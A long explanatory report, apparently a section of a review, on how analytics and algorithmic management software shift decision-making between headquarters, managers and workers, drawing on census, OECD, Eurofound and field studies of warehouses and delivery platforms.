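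This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account, in which decisions move to the centre once local knowledge can be transmitted. Labro gives much the same explanation, describing the data as a substitute for the plant manager's "private informational advantage". The opposite result was also possible, because detailed, up-to-date information is useful to plant managers too. A firm could have given them the forecasts and let them act faster.

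Performance incentives for plant managers became stronger. The researchers had expected centralization to weaken them, since there is less reason to reward a manager for results if someone else makes the decisions. But forecasts made targets more accurate, and firms tied bonuses and promotions more closely to meeting them. Managers who missed their targets were also more likely to lose their jobs or be moved. Plant managers could therefore have less control over their plants' results while their careers depended more on them.

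In *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, Labro and colleagues report that plants increasing their use of analytics became more efficient. These plants held less inventory, shipped more and made a narrower range of products. The narrower range may partly explain centralization, since a plant that makes fewer products is easier to direct from a distance.

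These plants were also not typical of all workplaces. Younger plants, professionally managed firms and stable industries used analytics most. Hayek, like Dogan and colleagues, would expect local knowledge to be least valuable where little changes, so the evidence comes disproportionately from places where headquarters could most easily do without the plant manager. A factory whose orders change every week might have kept more discretion.

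The figures for 2010 also depend on memory, because the Census Bureau added the questions on predictive analytics to its survey for 2015 and respondents had to recall what their plant did five years earlier. More than 70% of plants were already using some predictive analytics by 2010, according to the study that Wladawsky-Berger discusses. The comparison is therefore mostly between heavier and lighter users, and respondents could easily misremember how heavily their plant had relied on forecasts.

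A drop in the delegation measure can reflect a large or small loss of decision rights. A plant manager might be able to spend slightly less on a machine without approval, or he might no longer be able to give anyone a raise. The measure also does not show whether executives at headquarters make the decisions themselves or approve whatever price the model suggests.

### Information tools and communication tools

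In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) found that whether authority moves up or down within a firm depends on the kind of technology. They studied manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and measured how much autonomy workers and plant managers had and how many people each manager supervised.

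The starting point is a theory called management by exception, in which people solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to a superior. Better information technology means fewer problems are passed up, because people can more easily find answers themselves, while better communication technology means more are, because it is easier to ask.

Suppose a plant manager faces twelve kinds of problem. The first takes him 10 minutes to work out, the second 20, and so on, while referring any of them to headquarters takes an hour. If he refers a problem only when that is quicker, he decides the first six himself. The table shows the effect of halving either the time he needs to work out each problem or the time a referral takes.

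| | Time to solve problem number *k* himself | Time to refer it | Problems he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10*k* minutes | 60 minutes | 6 |
| Better information | 5*k* minutes | 60 minutes | 12 |
| Better communication | 10*k* minutes | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Both | 5*k* minutes | 30 minutes | 6 |

The results were in the direction the theory predicted. Plant managers had more autonomy and supervised more people in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which keeps a company's orders, stock, production and accounts in one system. Production workers had more autonomy in firms with software for designing products and controlling machines. In firms with data networks, both workers and plant managers had less autonomy.

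A plant manager who can look up the company's stock and orders in an enterprise resource planning database no longer has to ask headquarters about them. Goldfarb made this point about franchises, and the result for enterprise resource planning is some evidence for it from ordinary factories. The result is surprising because a single company-wide database sounds like what a central planner would want.

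It also seems to conflict with the census study, since both concern plant managers and software that supplies information. The results may differ because different people receive that information. According to Bloom and colleagues, enterprise resource planning helps plant managers solve their own problems. The forecasts in the American plants used data that headquarters had chosen to collect, and they were numerical and easy to send. Predictive analytics can reduce both costs in the example, and its net effect then depends on which it reduces more. The theory does not predict which cost will fall more, so it is consistent with either result for a new technology unless someone has first measured the costs.

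### Personnel data in Switzerland

The census study found that hiring and pay were among the decisions that moved up. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, looked specifically at personnel decisions and found the opposite association. Swiss organisations that analysed data about employees to inform decisions about them (HR analytics) had more decentralized decision rights than those that did not. This held both on a comprehensive measure and for operational and strategic decisions separately.

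Lehmann begins with the same two possibilities as the American researchers. HR analytics would favour headquarters if it reduced the advantage of knowing employees personally or took over parts of a decision. It can also give local managers information they did not have, which would favour them.

His theory includes another reason to decentralize. Employers often keep decisions to themselves because they cannot observe whether an employee is working in the firm's interest, which economists call the hidden action problem. If the software makes the employee's performance visible, the employer can let her decide and check the results later. The employee then has more decision rights but is monitored more closely, and she may be more cautious about using those rights.

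This complicates Lehmann's conclusion that Swiss organisations combine HR analytics with employee empowerment and have not created the "digital Taylorism" that critics fear. (Around 1900, the engineer Frederick Taylor wanted managers to plan every movement of a worker's job.) A firm could give employees more choices and also record everything they chose.

In *HR-Analytics*, a short summary for the Liechtenstein Institute, Lehmann advises managers who want to strengthen their employees' role to share the data with them quickly and fully, and to use the tools to support decisions rather than automate them. Sharing makes the local information advantage more likely to grow. If Lehmann is right, two firms could buy the same software and move authority in opposite directions because only one gave its branches access to the results. Comparing such firms would be a better test than comparing Swiss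 offices with American factories, which differ in too many other ways.

### Software that lets colleagues coordinate themselves

Most of the software discussed so far forecasts or reports. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines tools for planning and tracking shared work, such as Jira and Smartsheet. These tools let team members see who is doing what, divide up tasks and resolve conflicts without going to a manager. The researchers expected firms that adopted them to need fewer managers and to leave more decisions to other employees.

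The study covered 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019, using some 27 million job advertisements and a large database of online career profiles. A firm counted as an adopter from the first year it advertised a job requiring one of three such tools. By 2019, 1,251 firms had done so. The main analysis compared 622 adopters with 941 non-adopters in the same industries and of similar size, age, profitability and number of business lines.

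After adoption, managers' share of all employees fell by 0.81 percentage points relative to the other firms, a reduction of about 3% from an average share of about 25%. Job advertisements for non-managers also contained 5% more words connected with making one's own decisions and 7% more mentions of social skills such as teamwork and negotiation, which people need to coordinate directly with one another.

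The estimate for managers depends considerably on how one counts them.

| How the researchers counted | Change in managers' share after adoption |
|---|---|
| Main measure: upper and middle managers, as a share of employees in company accounts | −0.8 points |
| Adding the next level down, which includes first-line supervisors | −1.7 points |
| A newer classification of job levels | −1.2 points |
| Main measure, but with total employees also taken from career profiles | −0.2 points |

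All four estimates are negative, but the last is a quarter the size of the main one and has weak statistical support. The main measure divides a count of managers from online profiles by a count of employees from company accounts. If the proportion of managers with an online profile changed as firms adopted the tools, the measured share would change even if the firm's structure did not. The 3% figure is therefore best treated as approximate, though the negative direction seems fairly secure.

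The advertisements measure decentralization more directly than the number of managers does, but still indirectly. They record what a firm expects of the people it hires, and an employer can ask for someone who "takes ownership" and then insist on approving every detail of her work. The researchers tested the measures against an existing occupational survey and found a high correlation. This supports using the measures to compare occupations, but it is weaker evidence that they show whether a particular firm gave up control in the year it bought Jira.

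"Decentralization" also has a different meaning here than in the factory study. Labro and her co-authors studied decisions that plant managers lost to headquarters, while this study concerns decisions that managers may have lost to their subordinates. Both can happen in the same firm. A branch manager could lose control of prices and hiring to headquarters while the staff arrange their own tasks on a shared board.

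### Why fewer managers need not mean less authority

The share of managers can fall while their number rises, without anyone losing a job or a decision right. In the collaborative-software sample, the number of non-managers grew by about 4.6% a year and the number of managers by 2.8%. A firm that started with 25 managers and 75 other employees and grew at those rates would have nearly 26 managers a year later, but their share would have fallen from 25% to 24.7%.

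Even when managers leave, their departure does not show who now makes their decisions. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* distinguishes software that lets each manager supervise more people from software that reduces how much supervision people need. Both reduce the number of managers a firm needs, but only the second reliably decentralizes decisions. A third possibility, which matters for the factories, is that headquarters takes over those decisions.

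Suppose a firm's 100 workers raise 200 questions a week that someone has to decide, and each manager can handle 20. The firm needs ten managers. Each of the following changes would let it operate with five.

| | Managers | Decided by managers | Decided by workers | Decided by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring software doubles what each manager can handle | 5 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
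| Workers settle half the matters themselves | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Headquarters takes over half the matters | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The payroll saving is identical in all three cases. With monitoring software, each remaining manager makes twice as many decisions as before, so authority is concentrated in fewer people but stays within the branch. Payroll can also fall because a firm replaces a manager with a lower-paid one. The smaller managerial payrolls in the American factories are therefore weak evidence of centralization on their own. Labro and her co-authors' case depends on their separate finding that plants had less discretion.

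Counting layers of management has similar problems. Two firms can each have five managers among ten employees, one with a tall hierarchy and the other with a flat one. In research by Guadalupe and Wulf, cited in the collaborative-software paper, firms that invested more in communication technology had more layers, while the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive did not change. More layers could mean that employees now pass problems further up, or only that the firm found it cheaper to employ specialists in between.

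*Programmable Automation and the Locus of Decision-Making Power*, an older study that followed firms over time, distinguished authority over a decision from influence on it, and strategic decisions from operating ones. Computer-controlled production equipment flattened the hierarchy. But a manager who loses a layer of subordinates can gain influence, for instance because she is the only person left who understands the plant.

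Managers may also be necessary for the software to be useful. *The Power of Prediction*, a study of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants, found that plants using predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than competitors with similar inputs. They gained only if they also had certain other things, such as educated workers, large earlier investments in information technology, or a production process designed for efficient flow. Managerial capacity, whether measured by management practices or by the number of managers, also helped and made adoption more likely.

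This is consistent with the smaller payrolls in the census study, because a plant with plenty of managers could introduce analytics successfully and then cut some of those managers. But it suggests that the software does not simply replace managers, since a plant that cut them first might never benefit from it.

### Did the software move the decisions?

A firm that wants central control has good reason to buy software that gives headquarters better information, so centralization could come before the software. Or both could result from something else, such as a product range that requires the plants to work closely together.

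*Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms* examined who decides on information technology purchases in companies with several sites. Firms that had more to gain from internal coordination tended to centralize those purchases. This is some evidence that the need for coordination could be a common cause, since such firms might well buy more forecasting software and also centralize pricing, even if the forecasts did not cause the centralization. The study also found that most firms were neither fully centralized nor fully decentralized, and that sites within one firm often differed. A company-wide average can therefore hide differences between plants that kept their authority and plants that lost it.

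Labro and her co-authors addressed this problem by using increases in the government's demand for data. When an agency requires a plant to record more, the plant has more data for forecasting models, for reasons unrelated to whether headquarters trusts its manager. Their results held up under this check. The check would fail if the same government demands also led headquarters to supervise the plant more closely to ensure compliance, because authority would then move to headquarters with or without forecasts.

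In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunications costs that regulation created between countries. Firms use networks more where regulation makes them cheap, and this reason is again unrelated to a firm's own politics. But countries also differ in many other ways that affect delegation, including labour law and how much employers trust their staff. The check is most useful for the result on communication tools, because telephone and data charges have little to do with whether a firm buys design software.

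Lehmann used a doubly robust method, which combines a model of which organisations adopt HR analytics with a model of how organisations allocate decisions. It gives the right answer if either model is correct, but both models can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. Suppose trusting employers are more willing both to delegate and to share personnel data. If nothing in the data captures that trust, the estimated effect of the software will include the effect of trust.

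The collaborative-software researchers observed firms before and after adoption. Adopters and the matched firms showed no significant difference in trend beforehand, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already shedding managers. Most of the rise in decision-making language came in the year of adoption itself. Firms seem to have responded quickly to the tools, but a change in hiring could also explain the timing. The researchers dated adoption from the same job advertisements, so a firm that started hiring a new kind of team would begin to mention Jira and self-direction at the same time.

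They tested for this by leaving out information technology jobs, and then by leaving out every advertisement that mentioned the tools. The increases stayed about the same size. When they instead controlled for agile working methods, cloud computing, company culture and several other factors, the increase in social skills fell by almost half, but most of the increase in decision-making language remained. Some of the software's apparent effect was probably part of a wider change in how these firms organised work.

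The researchers also used adoption by a firm's peers to predict its own adoption. This method put the fall in managers' share at 6.2 points, more than seven times the main estimate. The larger estimate could be correct for firms that adopt because others do, but it could equally reflect a fashion for flat organisation that spread through an industry along with the tools. It would also mean that a planning board removed a quarter of a typical firm's managers, which is hard to believe. The researchers say this check does not replace a randomised experiment.

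The evidence would be much stronger if a chain introduced a system in randomly chosen branches first. Researchers could then compare branches with and without the system on who was allowed to change a price or a rota, how often they did so, and how often headquarters reversed them. These records would show both decision rights and real authority, which none of the measures above does.

Such an experiment would be especially useful for generative AI, because the factory data end in 2015 and the collaborative-software data in 2019, before it arrived. Most of the older tools mainly helped people either find information or pass it on, but a single AI assistant can do both, for example by answering a branch manager's question about stock and summarising her branch's week for head office. In the earlier example, halving the cost of both finding information and passing it on left the plant manager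 with the same six decisions, but an assistant that served only headquarters would have left him with three.

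## Surveys of managers, employers and workers

Several recent surveys have measured how free managers and workers feel to make decisions, which company records of who approves purchases or how many managers a firm employs cannot show. Managers who use algorithmic management tools tend to report more autonomy, while workers subject to the tools tend to report less.

### How common the tools are

Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Interviewers telephoned managers at firms with 20 or more employees between June and August 2024 and asked about 15 tools. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of the survey, gives these adoption rates:

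| Type of tool | What the tools do | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (4 tools) | Schedule work, allocate activities, assign clients, give task instructions | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring (7 tools) | Track completed work, working time, speed, location, the content or tone of calls and emails, fatigue, and health and safety | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
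| Evaluation (4 tools) | Set targets, reward good work, sanction poor work, keep a leaderboard | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| At least one of the 15 | | 90% | 79% | 40% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools. Most Japanese firms that had adopted such tools used only one type. An American adopter may therefore use software in most of its dealings with staff, while a Japanese one may use it only to record their hours.

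The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses even one tool, and its definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. An electronic time clock would probably count, although it only records hours. The headline figures therefore overstate how many firms have software that makes or prepares decisions about people. Firms were also more cautious where the consequences were more serious. Across all six countries, 23% used tools to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance.

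The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a European Commission poll, produced a much lower figure. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed used AI and algorithmic management, and another 21% planned to. (Mid-caps are somewhat larger than medium-sized companies.) Most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

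The Eurobarometer's definition also seems broad. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), it covers systems with or without AI, including those that only make recommendations. But the OECD identified adopters from a list of specific tools, whereas the Eurobarometer's 42% treats AI and algorithmic management as a single category. A manager who would say yes to "software that records working time" might not think of it as algorithmic management. The Eurobarometer also left out the largest companies, which are probably heavier users, and covered more of the EU than the OECD's four European countries. It took place about two years later, which should have raised its figure, so the differences in definitions and samples probably lowered it by more than the gap between the two surveys.

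The gap is even wider for tools that manage workers. In the European countries the OECD surveyed, 67% of firms had a monitoring tool. In the Eurobarometer, about 15% of companies used the tools to monitor performance and productivity, and about 13% used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The Eurobarometer gives these figures as 36% and 30%, but they must be shares of the 42% of companies that use the tools, because the figure for customer service, the most common use, is 47%.

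Surveys of workers give even lower figures. For its 2024 survey, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, interviewed more than 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries. Its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it determined their working hours. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers who said that a program did the task to a large extent or to some extent.

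These figures can be consistent with the OECD's because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses a tool on only a few people. If ten firms had 100 employees each, and eight of those firms used the software on 25 employees each, 80% of the firms would be adopters but only 20% of the workers would be subject to it.

EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, draws on the same Eurofound survey and reports that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. This is a share of workers, not firms, and it is close to the Eurobarometer's 42% only by coincidence. It also seems to come from a broader measure than the one in Eurofound's later report. The three percentages in that report add up to 47%, so 42.3% of workers could fall into at least one of its groups only if hardly anyone fell into two. Another EU survey, described in Digital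 Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, put the share at about a quarter.

Workers may also not know what software their employer uses. For example, someone who receives a rota from her supervisor may not know that a program generated it. In *Algorithmic Management: Awareness, Risks and Response of the Social Partners*, Holubová (2022) found that about a third of 1,395 respondents knew of algorithmic management tools at their workplace, a third believed there were none, and the rest did not know whether there were any.

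### What managers report

In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved. The OECD attributes this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy in making them. The extra information is a good reason to take the reported autonomy seriously, since whoever has the information often has the real authority. Greater speed is harder to interpret, because a manager may decide faster either when she has the facts at hand or when she simply accepts the software's recommendation.

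Sixty per cent of the managers also said they needed analytical skills, such as interpreting data, more than before, and only 3% said they needed them less. This is some evidence against the idea that most of them merely approve what the software shows them, though they may need those skills just to understand it.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools had observed at least one problem with them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision was wrong. In addition, 27% said that they or others could not follow the software's logic, and 27% said that it did not adequately protect workers' health. American firms used the most tools, and American managers were the most likely to report a problem.

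The accountability problem bears most directly on who decides. Managers normally answer for the decisions they make, so if nobody knows who is responsible for a wrongly assigned shift, the firm has probably not settled who had the right to assign it. CEC European Managers, an association of managers, argues in *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) that managers remain accountable for outcomes even if technical systems carry out daily control. They can then be blamed for choices they had no practical way to change.

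In the Eurobarometer survey of companies, 90% said that people made the decisions and only 2% used fully automated systems, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*. The Brussels Times reports the 2% as a share of decisions rather than of companies. The 90% is evidence about formal authority, since a company would give the same answer whether its managers changed half of the software's recommendations or none. 49% of companies said they did not trust such systems for decisions about staff, which suggests that many want a person to have the final say.

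### What workers report

The clearest reports of lost autonomy come from the Nordic countries. Jensen and Nørgaard (2024) and colleagues from several think tanks surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. Their report, *Computer in command*, was published by FEPS, a Brussels foundation linked to Europe's social democratic parties. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of workers experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy in their daily tasks, more work and more stress. Among Swedish warehouse workers, those more exposed to algorithmic management reported less autonomy.

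The survey also covered workers' influence over decisions and the transparency of management's decisions. Jensen and Nørgaard found that where both were high, firms could use algorithmic management without reducing workers' sense of autonomy. This suggests that the loss of autonomy depends partly on who has a say in how a firm uses the software. Another explanation is that employers who listen to their staff also choose milder tools. In Finland, fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about the algorithms.

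Nordic trade unions supported the research, and the sample consisted of union members in heavily exposed sectors, so the 76% figure does not describe Nordic workers in general. The comparison between more and less exposed members is less vulnerable to this problem, but it covers only one point in time, and employers who never gave their workers much freedom may buy more of this software.

Eurofound found that EU employees subject to algorithmic management faced higher demands and were more likely to say that technology set their pace of work. The results for job resources, which include autonomy and support from the organisation, were mixed. Performance monitoring was associated with fewer resources and worsened the effects of an already strained job. Automated task allocation did not change those effects, and automated scheduling eased them slightly, though the statistical support for this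 was marginal.

Monitoring does more harm than scheduling, even though a monitoring program only records choices, because it affects choices that workers made themselves, such as when to slow down or which task to do first. Many employees never chose their own shifts, so when a program takes over the rota, it is the supervisor who used to write it who loses a decision.

Freelancers who work online through platforms usually have no local supervisor. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of almost 4,000 of them in 15 EU countries, including software developers, teachers and people doing very small tasks. About 78% said platforms tracked their time, and 53% said platforms monitored their screens. Eurofound sorted the freelancers into four groups, partly by whether they could choose their own tasks.

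| Group | Share of workers | Choice of tasks | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Restricted | Heavy surveillance, rankings and sanctions |
| Gamified assignment | Almost a third | Restricted | Strong pressure from rankings, moderate monitoring |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Free | Heavy monitoring once a task begins |
| Low control | 14% | Free | Little monitoring, ranking or discipline |

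Nearly three-quarters therefore had limited choice over their tasks. Even among software developers, who are highly skilled, more than half were under comprehensive control. The restricted groups cover both assignment by the platform's software and assignment by a client, which differ in who decides. A client who picks a developer from a list makes a choice, but only among the people the platform has listed.

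The platform figures do not apply to ordinary employees, although CEC European Managers writes as if they do. About 78% of the online freelancers had their time tracked, while 19% of EU employees told Eurofound that a program monitored their performance.

### Why the answers differ

Managers and workers may both be right, with authority moving from workers to managers. Suppose a warehouse worker knows that a pallet takes 20 minutes to unload but tells his manager it takes 30. He can use the spare ten minutes as he likes. If software times every pallet, the manager can set the target at 20 and take control of those ten minutes from him. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that such tools can expand managers' powers well beyond what traditional supervision allowed.

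This explanation fits monitoring best. It also fits a complaint by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. According to its *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 63% of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers, but they mainly consulted managers. Managers may feel more in control partly because firms ask them about the software. Workers often have no similar way to give their views. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* found that 21% of EU employees had neither formal representation nor meetings where they could express their views.

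However, the surveys do not show autonomy moving from workers to managers within any workplace. The OECD interviewed managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and the Nordic researchers surveyed workers in four other countries, so no workplace was in both surveys. The managers were also describing a different kind of autonomy, their freedom to make managerial decisions, while the workers were describing their freedom in doing daily tasks. A manager who no longer has to ask headquarters for stock figures may gain autonomy without taking any from the people she supervises.

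Managers may also overstate their control unintentionally. A dispatcher who used to assign 40 orders an hour by hand and now approves 200 recommended by the software could easily feel that she decides more than before. She may instead be approving decisions that she no longer makes and cannot check. The 27% who reported problems following the software's logic are some evidence for this, since it is hard to correct a recommendation without knowing how the software reached it.

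*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, by Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi in Social Europe, reports on a survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight British call centres. Software scores the agents' calls, and the scores can affect up to 40% of their variable pay. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. At some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a bad score, but a manager who didn't understand the scoring might have little basis for changing it. This account comes mainly from the workers' side, and union representatives may underestimate what managers know.

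Overstatement probably does not explain all of the autonomy that managers reported. Most managers in the OECD survey did not report trouble following the software, and the research on enterprise resource planning found that some information tools do give plant managers more autonomy. A manager who gained authority over daily operations could also truthfully report more autonomy, even if headquarters had taken over larger matters, such as the hiring and spending decisions in the census data on delegation.

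A third explanation is that the survey misses the managers who lost the most, because they no longer have the job. Suppose ten supervisors each make 10 decisions a day. Software takes over 40 of the 100 decisions, and the firm keeps only five supervisors, who now make 12 decisions a day each. All five can truthfully report that they decide more, although supervisors as a group make 40% fewer decisions.

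Among middle managers this effect is probably too small to explain the results. The study of collaborative software found that managers' share of employees fell by about 3% after adoption. If 60 of 100 remaining managers reported more autonomy, adding three removed managers and counting them as having lost autonomy would reduce the share only from 60% to 58%. Different software in other countries could have removed more managers, but the number would have to be very large to reverse the result.

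The OECD interviewed mid-level managers but not first-line supervisors, which is a more serious gap. The shift leaders and dispatchers who used to make scheduling and dispatch decisions are the people most likely to lose them to a program. A mid-level manager could gain control from the supervisors below her without any of them losing their jobs, and the survey would record only her gain. Some of the authority that seems to have come from workers may have come from these supervisors.

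### Questions that could separate the explanations

A better survey would interview mid-level managers, first-line supervisors and workers in the same workplaces, before and after the software arrived. It would also use personnel records to find managers who had left. Instead of asking how much autonomy people have, it would ask about specific recent decisions, such as who assigned Tuesday's late shift and who could have changed it. The three explanations predict different answers:

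| Evidence | Authority moved from workers to managers | Managers overstate their control | Managers who lost authority are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a particular decision, according to everyone involved | Workers used to make it, and all agree that the manager now does | The manager names herself, but workers name the software or head office | A former supervisor used to make it |
| What managers do with bad recommendations | They correct many of them | They approve most of them | Those who remain may correct many of them |
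| What former managers say | They also gained decisions from workers | They, too, claim more control than the records show | They lost decisions before they left |

More than one explanation could be true in the same firm, so researchers would need to compare answers for each decision separately. For example, a manager might have taken control of work targets from her staff but only appear to control the rota.

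The survey should also cover who can change the software's settings, because a manager who can reject an assignment but can't change the target the software used to make it can correct only individual assignments.

Researchers would need to compare managers' answers about how often they override the software with the software's records, since managers may not remember how many recommendations they accepted. An independent reviewer would also have to judge a sample of the recommendations, so that researchers could count how many of the bad ones each manager changed and ask what happened to that manager afterwards.

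## Field studies of workplaces and public agencies

Field researchers can follow a single decision, such as whether a short pause goes on a warehouse worker's record, and ask who could have changed it, whereas surveys measure how free managers and workers feel in general. Field researchers often find that people who no longer make a decision still influence it, because they control some of the information the software uses.

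### A pause in the warehouse

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon's American warehouses. From 2020 to 2022, Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of their members, none of them managers and each from a different warehouse.

Workers scan barcodes on nearly everything they handle. The system uses the scans to calculate each worker's rate, the number of tasks completed per hour. According to posts in the communities, Amazon expected new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, to handle just over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. One worker said that managers treated even 99.6% of the expected rate as underperformance if they saw no good excuse.

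Cheon and Erickson do not identify who at Amazon sets the rate. In the workers' accounts, managers enforce the rate and correct the records behind it, but no worker describes a manager changing it. The authority to set it therefore probably lies above the warehouse floor, although workers have little way of knowing.

A worker sees her own rate on the screen at her workstation, while a manager can follow everyone's rate in real time on a laptop. Amazon did not always explain the system to new staff. One man learned of it in his first week, when managers told him how many packages he was handling and he wondered how they knew.

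The system sometimes logs a picker out of her scanner, so she stops scanning. After a gap of two to five minutes (the workers' figures vary), the system records "time off task", and her manager asks what she was doing. He can clear the record if he believes her, or give her a verbal warning and take the matter further if he doesn't. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

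Warehouse software detects a pause in work, but a manager decides whether it counts against the worker. This gives managers considerable authority, which they use unevenly. The system once recorded a worker as being on break for an hour when she had been working. She avoided trouble because she got on well with her managers, and she thought others might not have. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers were the one unpredictable part of the system for workers, which contradicts the view that such systems leave warehouse managers nothing to decide.

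Managers can also create records. Training a colleague or carrying empty containers produces no scans, so someone has to enter that time by hand. One worker said that managers could edit an employee's hours and sometimes hid hours to improve their own figures, including throughput per hour (total volume divided by total hours). For example, a team that handles 16,000 items in 80 hours processes 200 an hour. If its manager hides five of those hours, the figure rises to about 213, although nobody has worked any faster. This allegation comes only from the workers' side, but if true, it means that managers use their control over the records partly to meet their own targets.

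### Tricks that help workers meet the target

Workers change what the system records with what they call tricks. A picker whose assigned items are too far apart can log out of her scanner for five minutes. The system detects that nobody is collecting those orders and reassigns them to a colleague, who then has the long walk. When the picker logs back in, she will probably get a better route, having changed her assignment without asking anyone.

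Other tricks exploit how the system measures time. One worker whose cart had a printer printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them all in one spot instead of walking to each location. A worker shelving ten copies of the same book can scan the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put the pile away at once. Workers who need a short break sometimes ask a neighbour to scan an item at their station before the system detects the gap.

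Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks as "work games", a term from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. He worked in a factory where people tried to beat production quotas, and found that he and his colleagues became so absorbed in winning that they worked harder than the bonus alone could explain. They had chosen to play, but their employer got the extra output. Most of the warehouse tricks likewise help workers reach Amazon's rate. Workers regain some control over how and in what order they work, while the company still sets the goal. Cheon and Erickson therefore think Amazon is unlikely to stop the tricks.

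That may be too optimistic about tricks that only make the records look better. If Amazon bases future rates on recorded speeds, workers who exaggerate their speed could raise the target for everyone. The study contains no evidence on whether Amazon does this. Cheon and Erickson also found little sign of collective action. The interviewees were isolated and busy at work, so they rarely exchanged advice there and learned most of their tricks online. The tricks could gain a worker a few minutes or a better route, but they gave workers no say in the rate.

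### What delivery platforms keep and what they give up

Couriers who work for delivery apps have no on-site supervisor to persuade. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) follows the sociologists Vallas and Schor in treating platforms as a distinct form of governance. Vallas and Schor argue that platforms stay powerful by keeping a few important decisions and leaving many others to workers and customers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms divide these decisions roughly as follows.

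| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets which job | The platform | Workers can decline, usually within seconds |
| What the job pays | The platform | Couriers can sometimes raise a fee by declining |
| Who may use the app | The platform | Some workers challenge account closures in court |
| When to work | The worker | Some platforms reserve the best shifts for highly ranked workers |
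| How to do the job | The worker | The app tracks location and suggests routes |
| How well the worker did it | The customer | The platform decides what follows from a bad rating |

*Algorithmic management in limbo* (2026) draws on 33 interviews with workers and documents from 23 platforms. It distinguishes two forms of algorithmic management, one based on hierarchy and control and the other on matching and autonomy, so the table will not fit every platform.

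When a platform leaves a decision to workers, it may give them freedom or just more work. Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* summarises interviews by the sociologists Diana Enriquez and Janet Vertesi with people who worked for Uber, Lyft and Amazon. These companies automated parts of a middle manager's job and left much of the rest to the workers, who had to buy and manage their own equipment, work out how to earn enough, and ask other drivers online how to improve. Enriquez and Vertesi call this "automation by omission". Customers also do some of the supervising. A report by the research organisation Data & Society found that people used doorbell cameras to monitor, instruct and punish delivery drivers.

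Choosing one's own hours is a real decision right, and many workers value it. Having to work out alone what the platform rewards is closer to unpaid management work. Counting the decisions a platform leaves to workers would exaggerate their control, because the few decisions it keeps determine what they earn.

### Do evasions strengthen the system?

Dasgupta and colleagues studied how platforms react when couriers get around their rules. They held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers included engineers, product managers and operations staff.

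Some couriers turned down orders in the hope of a higher fee, and when enough of them did so, the fee rose. One platform responded by capping the fee at £45 per order. If couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the platform told the customer that no rider was available. Couriers could still refuse orders, but they could no longer push the fee above a limit set by the company. The cap also applied to couriers who had never tried to raise a fee.

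After couriers used fake GPS locations, platforms released new versions of the app and checked locations more closely. They also required facial recognition at regular intervals to stop people from sharing or renting accounts. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a gap often end up testing the system for the company without pay, because the company then closes the gap for everyone.

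Not all of these responses took legitimate control away from couriers. One platform introduced a two-digit code that couriers had to enter at handover, because some had marked meals as delivered without delivering them. The share of such cases fell from about 2% to about 0.2%. Couriers had no right to report false deliveries, so the code is weak evidence that evasion reduces workers' freedom. The fee ceiling is better evidence, because couriers were entitled to decline low offers.

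The managers could also describe only the evasions they had noticed, which they said they often discovered by chance and sometimes only after a week or two. One of them described the contest as "cat and mouse", with couriers inventing a new method each time the company blocked an old one. The interviews therefore show that platforms close particular gaps, but researchers would need to track fees, refusals and sanctions over time to show that couriers have less room overall than they did five years ago.

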